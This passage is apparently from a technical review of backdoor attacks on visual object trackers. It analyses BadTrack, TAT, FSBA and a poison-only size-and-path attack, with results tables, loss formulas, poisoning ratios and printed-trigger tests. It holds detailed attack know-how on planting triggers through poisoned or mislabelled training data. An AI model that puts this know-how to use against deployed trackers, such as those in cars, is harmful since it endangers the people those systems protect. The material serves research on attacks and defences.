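Huang and colleagues describe several behaviours of OSTrack that fit this account. In most cases the box leaves the object. It readily settles on a similar object if there is one, and otherwise may cover only the half of the object without the trigger. Occasionally the tracker alternates between finding and losing the object. It keeps following the object only when the background is very plain, as with a kite in the sky. Even then, it failed to keep following a white fox on white ground, presumably because the background resembled the fox. In another video, it followed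 a crab across a plain background until another object appeared, then switched to that object.

BadTrack is therefore untargeted, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues later set out to remove with TSBA.

### Results on SiamRPN++ and OSTrack

The table gives the AUC on LaSOT and the average overlap on GOT-10k, which are two names for the same quantity. The rows for clean training data show how much the patch disturbs a tracker without a backdoor.

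| Tracker | Training data | LaSOT, no trigger | LaSOT, trigger | GOT-10k, no trigger | GOT-10k, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Clean | 47.9 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 65.9 |
| SiamRPN++ | Clean-label poison | 49.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 40.5 |
| SiamRPN++ | Dirty-label poison | 46.9 | 7.2 | 66.3 | 13.2 |
| OSTrack | Clean | 68.1 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| OSTrack | Clean-label poison | 68.9 | 17.5 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
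| OSTrack | Dirty-label poison | 68.1 | 67.8 | 86.1 | 85.4 |

The patch alone lowers a normal tracker's score by at most about three points, so the backdoor causes the large drops. BadTrack's trigger covers 2.25% of the object's box, while FSBA's covers about 16% of a square object. Performance on clean videos barely changes, and on LaSOT the clean-label trackers score slightly higher than the normal ones.

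On GOT-10k with the trigger present, the backdoored OSTrack tends to either fit its object closely or miss it completely. Its box overlaps the object by more than 0.5 in 37.0% of frames and by more than 0.75 in 35.7%, so nearly every box that roughly fits also fits closely. The split is less clear for the clean-label SiamRPN++, where the corresponding figures are 44.1% and 19.3%.

Dirty-label poisoning works much better than clean-label poisoning on SiamRPN++. One likely reason is that it trains the tracker on triggers on top of objects, as in the attack. With clean labels, the tracker sees the trigger only on background and has to generalize the association to objects. But a more distinctive pattern nearly closes the gap. When Huang and colleagues replaced the chequered square with a patch of random colours, the clean-label attack cut the AUC of SiamRPN++ on LaSOT to 9.1. A plain white square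 was less effective and left it at 28.1.

Dirty-label poisoning has almost no effect on OSTrack. Huang and colleagues attribute this to transformer trackers learning from patches of the entire search region, which they believe makes these trackers more robust to wrong labels. They consider Siamese trackers easier to mislead because they evaluate each candidate region locally. Their attention maps show that the trigger draws OSTrack's attention away from the object after clean-label poisoning but not after dirty-label poisoning.

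The maps confirm that OSTrack did not learn the dirty-label backdoor, but they don't show why. Dirty-label poisoning also failed on a version of OSTrack that doesn't discard unpromising patches (68.1 without the trigger, 67.9 with it), so the discarding step is not the reason. Besides having different architectures, the two trackers were trained on different datasets, and OSTrack trained for 300 epochs compared with 20 for SiamRPN++. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has isolated the cause.

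Trigger size also matters. Huang and colleagues tried triggers of a fixed pixel size and found that a 10-pixel square had little effect, while a 20-pixel square disrupted even a normal tracker because it covered much of the smaller objects. They conclude that the trigger has to scale with the object. A printed patch would do this as the object moves towards or away from the camera, but they tested only digitally inserted triggers.

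### Triggering only some of the frames

Huang and colleagues ran two experiments on trigger timing, both with the clean-label OSTrack on LaSOT. In one, they put the trigger in the first $N$ frames after the template frame, with $N$ from 100 to 1,000. In the other, they put it in one frame out of every $M$, with $M$ from 10 down to 2. They published the results as curves without exact figures.

Triggering more frames did more damage in both experiments, but triggering only some frames did far less damage than triggering all of them. AUC and both precision scores stayed at roughly 40 or above with 1,000 triggered frames or with every second frame triggered, but all three were below 19 when every frame carried the trigger.

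Huang and colleagues explain the weaker result for $N = 1{,}000$ by saying that most LaSOT videos have about 3,000 frames or more, which overstates their length. Fan and colleagues give a median of 2,053 frames and a mean of about 2,500, and the shortest videos have 1,000. A thousand triggered frames therefore cover about 40% of an average test video and almost all of the shortest ones.

If OSTrack scored 17.5 while the trigger was present and returned to 68.9 as soon as it disappeared, its AUC would be about 48 with the trigger in 40% of the frames. If the tracker never recovered, the AUC would stay near 17.5. A score of about 40 is much closer to full recovery. With the trigger in every second frame, the same rough calculation gives 43 for full recovery, which is also close to the range that Huang and colleagues plotted.

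This agrees with the recoveries seen in individual videos. Once the trigger is gone, the object is again the best match for the clean template. After FSBA's one-shot attack, by contrast, the template contains the trigger, so clean frames don't help in the same way.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the damage is proportional to the number of triggered frames, regardless of where they fall in the video. However, they tested only an unbroken run of triggered frames at the start and single triggered frames at even intervals. A short run when tracking is difficult, such as when the object speeds up or passes a lookalike, might do more harm than the same number of frames elsewhere.

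### How far the box can drift

Recovery requires the object to be inside the next search region. For the 60 by 80 pixel object, that region is 279 pixels wide, so it extends about 140 pixels to each side of the last predicted box's centre. If the box keeps its size, the limits for a sideways error are:

| Distance between the centres of box and object | Part of the object in the next search region |
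|---|---|
| Up to 110 pixels | All of it |
| 140 pixels | Half |
| 170 pixels or more | None |

The vertical limits are about 100 pixels for the whole object and 180 for any part of it, because the object is taller than it is wide. OSTrack's formula gives a search region of 277 pixels, so its limits are almost the same.

These numbers may explain why triggering every second frame is so much weaker than triggering every frame. OSTrack picks its new position from within the current search region, so one triggered frame can move the centre of the box by at most about 140 pixels in each direction. If the object was centred and has hardly moved, part of it is still inside the next search region, and a clean frame gives the tracker a chance to return to it. A second triggered frame could move the box up to another 140 pixels, leaving the object outside the search region.

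A long run of triggered frames can also slowly separate the box from the object. If the box settles on a parked car while the object moves away at 5 pixels per frame, the object is out of the tracker's reach after 34 frames, a little over a second at 30 frames per second. Removing the trigger after that doesn't help unless the object comes back.

### A benchmark that restarts lost trackers

Huang and colleagues also tested SiamRPN++ on VOT2018, a benchmark from an annual tracking competition, where the attack looks mild if judged by accuracy alone. When the trigger appears, accuracy falls from 0.602 to 0.520 with clean-label poisoning and from 0.609 to 0.478 with dirty-label poisoning.

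Accuracy here means the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes while the tracker is still following its object. When the tracker loses the object, the benchmark restarts it with a correct box. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmtrack.models.sot.siamrpn*, which implements the test for SiamRPN++, a predicted box that doesn't overlap the true one counts as a failure, and the restart comes five frames later. *A Novel Performance Evaluation Methodology for Single-Target Trackers* (2015), which sets out the method, excludes the first few frames after each restart from the accuracy score.

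A tracker could follow an object with an overlap of 0.6 for 15 frames, lose it in the next frame, restart five frames later, and keep repeating this cycle. It would fail every 20 frames but still have an accuracy of 0.6. On LaSOT, which has no restarts, it would score close to zero if it never found the object again.

The failures appear in a separate score, robustness, which counts how often the tracker has to restart. With the trigger present, it rises about sevenfold after clean-label poisoning (from 0.272 to 1.939) and more than twentyfold after dirty-label poisoning (from 0.328 to 7.698). Expected average overlap, which reflects both accuracy and failures, falls from 0.368 to 0.075 after clean-label poisoning and from 0.333 to 0.014 after dirty-label poisoning.

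Restarting also complicates the attack, because the tracker cuts a new template from the frame where it restarts. If that frame carries the trigger, the template is no longer clean, and the test conditions for the rest of the video differ from those on LaSOT.

### BadTrack compared with FSBA

Huang and colleagues compare their dirty-label attack with FSBA on SiamRPN++, using the scores that Li and colleagues published for FSBA. BadTrack costs far less accuracy on clean videos:

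| Benchmark | Attack | Normal tracker, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaSOT | FSBA | 48.8 | 38.4 | 5.6 |
| LaSOT | BadTrack, dirty-label | 47.9 | 46.9 | 7.2 |
| GOT-10k | FSBA | 67.4 | 54.2 | 16.6 |
| GOT-10k | BadTrack, dirty-label | 68.3 | 66.3 | 13.2 |

FSBA lowers clean performance by 10 points on LaSOT and 13 on GOT-10k, while BadTrack lowers it by 1 and 2 points, respectively. Huang and colleagues say the two attacks perform comparably when the trigger appears, but judge BadTrack better overall.

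The last column is not a like-for-like comparison, however, because FSBA's scores come from its few-shot mode, which shows the trigger in only the first 10% of frames, whereas BadTrack shows it in every frame after the first. In one-shot mode, FSBA uses a single triggered frame and still cuts the AUC of SiamRPN++ on LaSOT to 7.4, which is about as much damage as BadTrack does with roughly 2,500 triggered frames.

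The comparison also omits the clean-label version of BadTrack, which is harder to spot in a dataset but leaves SiamRPN++ with an AUC of 19.5. Li and colleagues trained their SiamRPN++ on three of the four datasets that Huang and colleagues used, though the two normal trackers score about the same.

FSBA suits an attacker who supplies the finished tracker and can get the trigger onto the object before tracking starts. An attacker who can only contaminate a dataset can use BadTrack, which also works when the trigger appears only after tracking has begun. However, the trigger must stay in view for as long as the attacker wants the object to stay lost.

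### Trackers that learn during the video

BadTrack had little effect on DiMP, a tracker that takes in several frames at once and keeps optimising its model of the object during the video. After clean-label poisoning, the trigger lowered DiMP's AUC on LaSOT from 54.4 to 49.6. It also lowered an unpoisoned DiMP's AUC from 55.3 to 54.7, so the backdoor accounts for about four points of the drop.

Huang and colleagues mention two features of DiMP that could explain this. It doesn't divide its input into a small template and a larger search region, so the attacker can't rely on the trigger being cropped out of one and kept in the other. It also learns online, so if it is still tracking the object when the trigger first appears, it can store triggered views as examples of the object, which would counteract the association learned in training. Testing the poisoned DiMP with online updates switched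 off would help separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report doing this.

It is also uncertain whether simple data poisoning works on newer video models. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) tested BadNets and three other standard image backdoors on SAM2, a model that outlines an object throughout a video after the user marks it with a point, box or mask. With 5% of the training data poisoned, all four had a 0% success rate on the DAVIS videos when the user gave a box or a mask. When the user gave a point, the Blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, succeeded 3.4% of the time. SAM2 can still be backdoored, since an attack designed for such models succeeded 95.3% of the time with a point. The comparison did not include BadTrack.

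## Making a tracker follow the trigger: the TAT attack

FSBA and BadTrack make a tracker lose its object, but the attacker cannot control where the box goes next. *TAT* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a targeted backdoor that moves the box onto the trigger. *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking* (Cheng, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same attack, gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for the car it is supposed to follow.

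On OTB100, a SiamRPN++ tracker with this backdoor puts the centre of its box within 20 pixels of the trigger's centre in 97.8% of frames. On clean videos, its AUC is 64.6, compared with 65.1 for a normally trained copy.

Like FSBA, TAT assumes that the attacker controls training. An attacker can also redirect a tracker without a backdoor. In *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) had already used adversarial perturbations to steer Siamese trackers to a false target.

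### A trigger in both crops

A Siamese tracker moves its box to whatever best matches the template, so a trigger can attract the box only if it resembles something in the template. TAT therefore puts a trigger in both the template and the search region, which Cheng calls double trigger poisoning.

The attacker also falsifies the labels of these training pairs, replacing the normal label map with one that is 0 everywhere except for a single 1 at the trigger's position. If the trigger's horizontal position in the search region is $x_s$, its column in the map is

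$$x_m=\mathrm{round}\left(\left(x_s-\frac{W_t}{4}\right)\cdot\frac{W_m}{W_s-\frac{W_t}{2}}\right),$$

where $W_t$, $W_s$ and $W_m$ are the widths of the template, the search region and the map. The rows work the same way. Take a template 127 pixels wide, a search region 255 pixels wide and a map of 25 by 25 cells. A trigger 40 pixels to the right of the centre has $x_s = 167.5$, which gives column 18, about five cells to the right of the middle.

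The object also appears in both crops, but its label is now 0. The tracker learns to match the triggers to each other and ignore the object when both crops contain a trigger.

Cheng tested whether the template needs a trigger by training a SiamRPN++ with triggers only in the search region. The tracker's box landed on the trigger in 3.1% of frames, about chance level. BadTrack can work with a clean template because it only has to lower the object's score.

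### Making a faint trigger work

A black-and-white square like the one in BadNets would be easy to see, so Cheng uses a second network to produce fainter triggers. This generator, $g$, takes a small piece $I$ of the crop and returns a pattern, which the attacker blends into the same piece:

$$\hat I=(1-\mu)\,I+\mu\,g(I).$$

The blending weight $\mu$ is 0.2 for SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++, and 0.1 for STARK, a transformer tracker. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 and the generator's pattern has a brightness of 200 there, the blended pixel has a brightness of 120 when $\mu$ is 0.2 and 110 when $\mu$ is 0.1.

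The trigger is faint but large. It measures 64 by 64 pixels in both crops, so it covers about a quarter of a 127-pixel template and 6% of a 255-pixel search region. Cheng concedes that people can still see it.

Faint triggers cause a problem for the attack. Most of each blended piece is still the original image, and the generator's pattern depends on that image, so the triggers in the two crops can look quite different to the tracker. Cheng adds a contrastive loss to bring their features together. Let $F_t^i$ and $F_s^i$ be the features of a template and a search region that both contain triggers, $F_s^j$ the features of an unrelated clean search region, and $\pi$ a small extra network that converts features into vectors. The loss is

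$$L_{\mathrm{NCE}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\pi(F_t^i)\cdot\pi(F_s^i)\big)}{\exp\big(\pi(F_t^i)\cdot\pi(F_s^j)\big)+\exp\big(\pi(F_t^i)\cdot\pi(F_s^i)\big)}.$$

Each product measures similarity. If the triggered template is equally similar to both search regions, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If its similarity is 2 to the triggered region and 0 to the clean one, the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore makes the triggered template's features more similar to those of the triggered search region and less similar to those of the clean one. FSBA's feature loss, by contrast, does not push the features in any particular direction.

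Without the contrastive loss, the backdoored SiamRPN++ found the trigger in only 3.2% of frames. Cheng ran this test at the usual blending weight, so it doesn't show whether a more visible trigger would need the contrastive loss.

### Keeping the tracker on its object until the trigger appears

A tracker trained only on double triggers may treat a trigger in the template as the thing to look for, and so lose the real object even when the search region is clean. Cheng prevents this with single trigger regularisation. In some training pairs, the attacker puts a trigger in the template but leaves the search region and the labels unchanged, so the tracker has to find the real object despite the trigger.

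The complete loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=\alpha L_{\mathrm{DTP}}+\beta L_{\mathrm{STR}}+\delta L_{\mathrm{NCE}}+L_{\mathrm{Track}}.$$

$L_{\mathrm{DTP}}$ applies to pairs with two triggers, $L_{\mathrm{STR}}$ to pairs with a trigger in the template only, and $L_{\mathrm{Track}}$ to clean pairs. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, and $\delta$ is 0.1. Of every 20 training samples, one gets two triggers and one gets a trigger in the template. The extra work roughly doubles the training time of SiamRPN++, from 3.3 to 6.5 hours per epoch.

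The table shows what each part contributes for SiamRPN++ on OTB100.

| Training | AUC, no trigger | AUC, trigger in template only | Box on trigger, triggers in both (% of frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAT | 64.6 | 61.4 | 97.8 |
| Without the double trigger | 64.1 | 62.4 | 3.1 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 63.7 | 62.5 | 3.2 |
| Without single trigger regularisation | 63.7 | 38.0 | 99.9 |

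Single trigger regularisation makes the attack slightly less reliable but raises the AUC with a triggered template from 38.0 to 61.4. The attacker can therefore get a trigger into the template at the start, let the tracker follow the right object for several minutes, and choose when to show the trigger in the scene. FSBA doesn't allow this delay because its trigger in the template disrupts tracking immediately.

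### How often the box lands on the trigger

Cheng tested TAT on four benchmarks: OTB100, GOT-10k, LaSOT and UAV123 (a set of 123 videos). In the main test, the template has a trigger in its bottom right corner, and every later search region has one at a random position 40 pixels from its centre.

The last two columns of the table below show how often the box lands on the trigger when both crops contain one. They give precision with the trigger as the target for OTB100 and UAV123, normalised precision (a variant of the same score) for LaSOT, and the share of frames in which the box and the trigger overlap by more than 0.5 for GOT-10k.

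| Benchmark | Tracker | AUC, normal tracker, no trigger | AUC, backdoored, no trigger | AUC, backdoored, trigger in template only | Box on trigger, normal tracker (%) | Box on trigger, backdoored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | SiamRPN++ | 65.1 | 64.6 | 61.4 | 15.4 | 97.8 |
| OTB100 | SiamFC++ | 66.5 | 66.2 | 58.9 | 18.9 | 99.8 |
| OTB100 | STARK | 65.8 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 0.6 | 99.8 |
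| UAV123 | SiamRPN++ | 59.0 | 58.6 | 56.8 | 33.7 | 96.5 |
| UAV123 | SiamFC++ | 61.4 | 61.1 | 58.3 | 17.8 | 98.9 |
| UAV123 | STARK | 63.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 0.7 | 99.2 |
| LaSOT | SiamRPN++ | 50.1 | 49.4 | 47.0 | 15.6 | 91.0 |
| LaSOT | SiamFC++ | 54.2 | 53.0 | 47.3 | 19.3 | 99.9 |
| LaSOT | STARK | 59.3 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 1.4 | 99.9 |
| GOT-10k | SiamRPN++ | 67.4 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 8.1 | 87.5 |
| GOT-10k | SiamFC++ | 74.8 | 74.1 | 70.0 | 2.9 | 98.5 |
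| GOT-10k | STARK | 73.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 1.1 | 99.3 |

TAT's backdoor lowers AUC on clean videos by at most 1.8 points. On LaSOT, it lowers SiamRPN++'s AUC by 0.7 points, whereas FSBA lowered it by about ten.

A trigger placed only in the template does more harm, especially to SiamFC++, which loses 7.3 points on OTB100. Cheng gives no scores for a normal tracker with a triggered template, so some of that loss may come from the pattern covering a quarter of the crop rather than from the backdoor.

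SiamRPN++ resists the attack better than SiamFC++ on every benchmark. Cheng suggests this is because SiamRPN++ makes separate predictions from three layers of features and merges them, as an ensemble does. But even a SiamRPN++ without a backdoor lands on the trigger in a third of the frames on UAV123. The same generator makes both triggers, so they may look similar enough to attract a normal tracker.

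A tracker can find the trigger without fitting its box closely to it. On OTB100, SiamFC++ nearly always puts its box in the right place, but the average overlap with the trigger is only 0.56. A square box with the right centre has that overlap if it is about a third too wide and too tall. This may be because Cheng's loss for double triggers trains only the classification branch, so the regression branch isn't trained to size a box around a trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same tracker reaches an overlap of 0.89 on GOT-10k.

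Cheng also makes the test easier by fixing the trigger's position relative to the search region, so the trigger moves with the tracker and is always within reach. The results show that the box reliably jumps to a trigger 40 pixels away, but not how well it would follow a trigger carried through a scene by someone who might walk too fast or pass behind something.

### The cosine window and its two effects

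The penalty that Bertinetto and colleagues added to SiamFC's score map takes the form of a cosine window, which many later trackers also use. The window is a smooth hill with the value 1 at the centre and close to 0 at the edges. In the SiamRPN++ that Cheng attacked, the final score at each position is

$$M_f=0.58\,M_p+0.42\,C,$$

where $M_p$ is the network's own score and $C$ is the height of the window.

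A made-up example with one row of seven cells shows how this affects the attack. The window's heights are 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The network always scores the object 0.60. It scores the trigger 0.95 at first, then 0.55 when motion blurs it.

| Frame | What is there | Distance from centre | Network's score | Window | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object | 0 cells | 0.60 | 1.00 | **0.77** |
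| 1 | Trigger | 2 cells | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 2 | Object | 0 cells | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Trigger | 1 cell | 0.95 | 0.75 | **0.87** |
| 3 | Object | 1 cell | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Trigger, blurred | 0 cells | 0.55 | 1.00 | **0.74** |

In frame 1, the network scores the trigger much higher than the object, but the window keeps the box on the object. In frame 2, the trigger is closer, and the box moves to it. The tracker then centres the next search region on the trigger, so in frame 3 the window lowers the object's score relative to the trigger's. The network now scores the object slightly higher, so without the window the box would return to it.

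The window can even hold the box in place after the trigger has gone. Suppose the network gives the empty spot at the centre 0.10, and its final score is 0.48. The box returns to an object one cell away, which still scores 0.66, but not to one two cells away, which scores only 0.45.

Cheng works out how much better than the object the trigger has to score. If the object is at the centre, the trigger wins only when the network's score for it exceeds the object's by more than $0.724\,(1-C)$, where $C$ is the window's height at the trigger and 0.724 is 0.42 divided by 0.58. Cheng measured the attack's success at five distances on OTB100, again with SiamRPN++:

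| Distance of trigger from centre (pixels) | Window height | Lead the trigger needs | Box on trigger (% of frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.728 | 0.20 | 97.8 |
| 50 | 0.562 | 0.32 | 89.6 |
| 60 | 0.396 | 0.44 | 74.4 |
| 70 | 0.137 | 0.62 | 54.3 |
| 80 | 0.062 | 0.68 | 40.2 |

The network's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a lead of 0.68 is hard to achieve. When Cheng removed the window and put the trigger anywhere in the search region, the box landed on it in 98.8% of frames. Evidently the tracker recognises distant triggers, but the window keeps the box away from them.

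The 97.8% figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of 40 pixels. Cheng placed the trigger far enough from the target not to cover it, but kept it close because a more distant trigger is less likely to outscore the target. In a real scene, an attacker would have to bring the trigger close to the object to move the box reliably.

STARK has no such protection, because it predicts a single box directly, without a cosine window or any smoothing of the box (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Visual Tracking*). This design may help the trigger reach 99.8% on OTB100 despite being half as strong, though SiamFC++ reaches the same figure with a window. It also means nothing in STARK favours the trigger's position once the box has moved there.

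Some versions of STARK keep the first template but replace a second one during the video. If the tracker's box is on the trigger when this happens, the new template will show the trigger and whatever surrounds it. The tracker might then keep following the person who carried the trigger after the pattern has gone. Cheng doesn't report a test of this.

### Tests with a printed trigger

Cheng also ran the backdoored SiamFC++ on a laptop connected to a camera. The template's trigger was still digital, but the trigger in the scene was a pattern printed on paper. The tracker followed a person steadily until the paper came into view. Its box then moved to the paper and stayed there as the paper turned, tilted and changed in size. After the paper disappeared, the tracker worked normally again.

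Cheng attributes the attack's persistence mainly to the cosine window, which gives the trigger an advantage once the box is on it. To check this, Cheng filmed two similar scenes with SiamRPN++, one with the window on and one with it off. With the window on, the box stayed on the paper even when the paper moved so fast that it blurred, which is consistent with frame 3 of the made-up example. The evidence is thin because Cheng shows only a few frames from two separate recordings and gives no success rates.

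A variant called TAT-EOT deals with blur during training instead. The attacker randomly varies the rotation, brightness, blur and noise of the triggered search regions so that the tracker learns to recognise a distorted trigger. In Cheng's recordings, which again come without scores, TAT-EOT worked better than the basic attack under rotation, changes in size, fast movement, dim light and partial covering of the paper.

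None of these tests demonstrates a fully physical attack. The attacker still has to get a trigger into the template, either by interfering with the software or by having the pattern on or beside the object when someone draws the first box.

### What happens after the trigger has gone

In one experiment, Cheng attacked only the first 10% of each OTB100 video, about 59 frames on average, and compared the result with published attacks on SiamRPN++. TAT lowered precision by 75.3 points and FSBA by 74.6. Four adversarial attacks without backdoors lowered it by 29.8 to 57.7 points.

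These figures measure how much worse the tracker became at following the real object, not how often it followed the trigger, so they can't show TAT's main advantage over FSBA. The 0.7-point difference is also too small to make TAT the stronger attack. Cheng says that TAT needs fewer triggered frames than its rivals, but this isn't true of all of them. FSBA's few-shot mode also puts the trigger in only the first 10% of frames, and Huang and colleagues describe one of the adversarial attacks, by Chen and colleagues, as altering only the first frame.

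In most videos, the backdoored SiamRPN++ must have failed to find its object again after the trigger disappeared. Its precision is 85.2% on clean videos, and the attack lowers this by 75.3 points, to about 10%. If the tracker had recovered as soon as the trigger disappeared, it would have followed the object for the remaining 90% of the video, and its precision would have been around 77%.

The trigger in the template can't explain this, because on its own it leaves precision at 81.6%. The lasting damage must come from the triggers in the search regions. If Cheng placed them as in the main test, each one moved the box 40 pixels from its last position in a random direction. After $n$ such moves, the box is typically about $40\sqrt{n}$ pixels from where it started, at the scale of the crop. That is 126 pixels after 10 frames and 307 after 59, while the search region extends only about 127 pixels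 to each side. By the time the triggers stopped, the object was probably far outside the search region.

BadTrack's tracker usually recovered when its trigger disappeared, but TAT can move the box away from the object. Once the object is outside the tracker's search area, a nearly intact template doesn't help. By this rough calculation, ten triggered frames might be enough, but Cheng doesn't report a test with so few. The tracker did recover in the laptop test, presumably because the person was still close to the paper.

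### Which trackers TAT has been shown to work on

Huang and colleagues list TAT as an attack on Siamese trackers only and count BadTrack's success against a transformer tracker as an advantage. However, Cheng's thesis also tests TAT on STARK, a transformer tracker, and the attack works better there than on SiamRPN++.

The disagreement is partly about names. Cheng calls STARK a transformer-based tracker in one place and lists it among the Siamese-based networks in another. Both descriptions fit because, as Yan and colleagues explain, STARK first passes the template and the search region through a convolutional backbone, as a Siamese tracker does, and then combines their features in a transformer.

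TAT's contrastive loss, like FSBA's feature loss, needs separate features for each crop, which STARK's backbone provides but OSTrack does not. A more visible trigger might make the contrastive loss unnecessary, but Cheng's tests don't include a tracker like OSTrack.

It is also unclear how Cheng adapted the false labels to STARK. The method moves the 1 in a map of object positions, but STARK predicts the corners of the box. The attacker would presumably have to move the corners to the trigger, which would also teach the tracker what size of box to draw. That would fit STARK's results on OTB100, where its average overlap with the trigger was 0.91, the highest of the three trackers.

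Cheng also trained a version called TAT-DA to evade two standard defences, STRIP and Fine-Pruning. Later attacks try to work without controlling the training. In TSBA, Zhang and colleagues place triggers on both the object and a chosen part of the background in the training videos. They design the trigger using a contrastive loss before the victim starts training. In *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025) also poison only the data, and aim to control the size and path of the box.

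## Changing the size and path of the tracked box with poisoned data

Gu and colleagues use poisoned training data to plant a backdoor that can make a tracker's box grow, shrink, stay still or move along a chosen path. At the strongest enlargement setting on GOT-10k, a backdoored SiamFC++ has a size ratio of 1.78, compared with 1.07 for a tracker trained on clean data.

A box of the wrong size may still contain its object, so this kind of failure is harder to notice than a lost target. It can still matter, because a car that estimates distance from apparent size would underestimate its distance from a pedestrian if the box around them was too large.

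Li, Shi and colleagues had already used adversarial perturbations to make SiamFC++ follow a complicated path on GOT-10k videos while the false target gradually shrank.

### Teaching the tracker that the trigger is the object

BadTrack teaches a tracker that the trigger is background. Gu and colleagues use the same ingredients to teach it the opposite, in two versions:

- In the dirty-label version, the attacker moves the annotated box onto the trigger, so the tracker learns to treat the trigger as the object it should follow. BadTrack's dirty-label version moves the box away from the trigger.
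- In the clean-label version, the attacker puts the trigger on top of the real object and leaves the annotation correct. The tracker learns the trigger as part of the object's appearance. BadTrack's clean-label version puts the trigger beside the object.

If a tracker treats the trigger as its object, an attacker should be able to move the box by moving the trigger and resize the box by resizing the trigger. The TAT attack by Cheng and colleagues also draws the box to a trigger, but it requires the attacker to control the training.

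### Size and path results

Gu and colleagues measure the attack in two ways. The size ratio is the predicted box's size divided by its normal size, so it is below 1 when the box shrinks and above 1 when it grows. The path slope measures how fast the box moves and is close to 0 when the box stays still.

The attacker chooses a size setting from 0.90 to 1.10, where 1.00 means no change, and a movement setting, β, from 0.1 to 0.4. Another setting holds the box still. The table gives the results for SiamFC++ on GOT-10k.

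| Training data | Size ratio at 0.90 | Size ratio at 1.00 | Size ratio at 1.10 | Slope, held still | Slope at β = 0.1 | Slope at β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.051 | 1.062 | 1.071 | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Random frames, dirty-label | 0.743 | 1.052 | 1.544 | 0.004 | 0.097 | 0.276 |
| Random frames, clean-label | 1.002 | 1.072 | 1.351 | 0.008 | 0.089 | 0.150 |
| Whole videos, dirty-label | 0.732 | 1.086 | 1.781 | 0.005 | 0.093 | 0.291 |
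| Whole videos, clean-label | 0.728 | 1.067 | 1.733 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.291 |

At the neutral setting of 1.00, the backdoored trackers draw boxes nearly the same size as the clean tracker's. The trigger therefore doesn't distort the box unless the attacker wants it to.

When the attacker holds the box still, the slope falls to about a tenth of the clean tracker's. The clean tracker's box moves with the object, so a slope near zero means the backdoored tracker has stopped following it.

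The slope is close to β at the smallest movement setting but falls further below it as β rises. With whole-video, dirty-label poisoning, the slope is 0.168 at β = 0.2, 0.231 at 0.3 and 0.291 at 0.4. The cosine window may be one reason, because a faster path puts the trigger farther from the centre of each search region, where the window lowers its score.

SiamRPN++ is harder to control, as it was for TAT. At the 1.10 setting, its largest size ratio is 1.657 on GOT-10k and 1.502 on OTB100, both with whole-video, clean-label poisoning.

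A few of the published values look like misprints. One backdoored SiamFC++ on OTB100 has a ratio of 1.736 at the 0.90 setting, where its box should shrink. The clean SiamRPN++ on GOT-10k has a ratio of 1.114 at the 1.05 setting but 0.120 at 1.10. The path results for SiamRPN++ on GOT-10k are identical for random frames and whole videos, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Poisoning random frames or whole videos

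An attacker with a limited number of frames to poison can scatter them across many videos or poison every frame of a few videos. Gu and colleagues call these random frame poisoning and random video poisoning.

Choosing between poisoning random frames and whole videos matters most for clean-label attacks. At the 0.90 setting, clean-label poisoning of random frames hardly shrinks SiamFC++'s box (1.002, compared with 1.051 for the clean tracker), while poisoning whole videos shrinks it to 0.728. The gap is even clearer for SiamRPN++ on OTB100, where the slope at β = 0.4 is 0.048 with random frames (slightly above the clean tracker's 0.032) and 0.216 with whole videos.

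With dirty labels, whole videos have a smaller and less consistent advantage. They strengthen the attack on SiamFC++ somewhat, especially when the attacker enlarges the box. But on SiamRPN++ they slightly weaken enlargement, lowering the ratio from 1.526 to 1.479 on GOT-10k and from 1.338 to 1.291 on OTB100.

According to the abstract in ZTE Communications' *Table of Content* (2025), whole-video poisoning exploits correlations between the frames of a video. Siamese trackers train on pairs of frames from the same video, which suggests how this could work. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of the data:

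| Frames in the training pair | Random frames | Whole videos |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the trigger | 1% | 10% |
| Only one has the trigger | 18% | 0% |
| Neither has the trigger | 81% | 90% |

Poisoning whole videos gives the tracker ten times as many chances to match one trigger with another. It also avoids pairs in which only one crop contains the trigger. These pairs can weaken a clean-label backdoor because their annotations are correct, so the tracker learns to find the object by its other features. TAT's single trigger regularisation relies on the same effect.

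Dirty-label poisoning can still benefit from pairs in which only one image has the trigger. If the template is clean and the search region contains a trigger, moving the labeled box onto the trigger teaches the tracker to follow it instead of the object. This would explain why poisoning random frames works much better with dirty labels than with clean ones.

Random frames with clean labels enlarge the box somewhat, reaching a ratio of 1.351 on SiamFC++. This may be because a tracker that still recognises the object can include a large trigger as part of it. A small trigger leaves the object's edges visible, so the tracker is less likely to shrink the box.

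Poisoning whole videos rather than random frames also changes what a person checking the dataset would see. If 10% of frames were poisoned at random, nearly every 150-frame video would contain triggers, about 15 on average. If 10% of videos were poisoned instead, someone who watched ten videos at random would have a 35% chance of seeing no trigger, but anyone who opened a poisoned video would see the trigger throughout.

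### How a small error can add up

A tracker uses the previous box to set the position and size of the region it searches in the next frame, and it predicts the object's location relative to that region. If it makes the same relative error in every frame, the error in the full image can grow from frame to frame.

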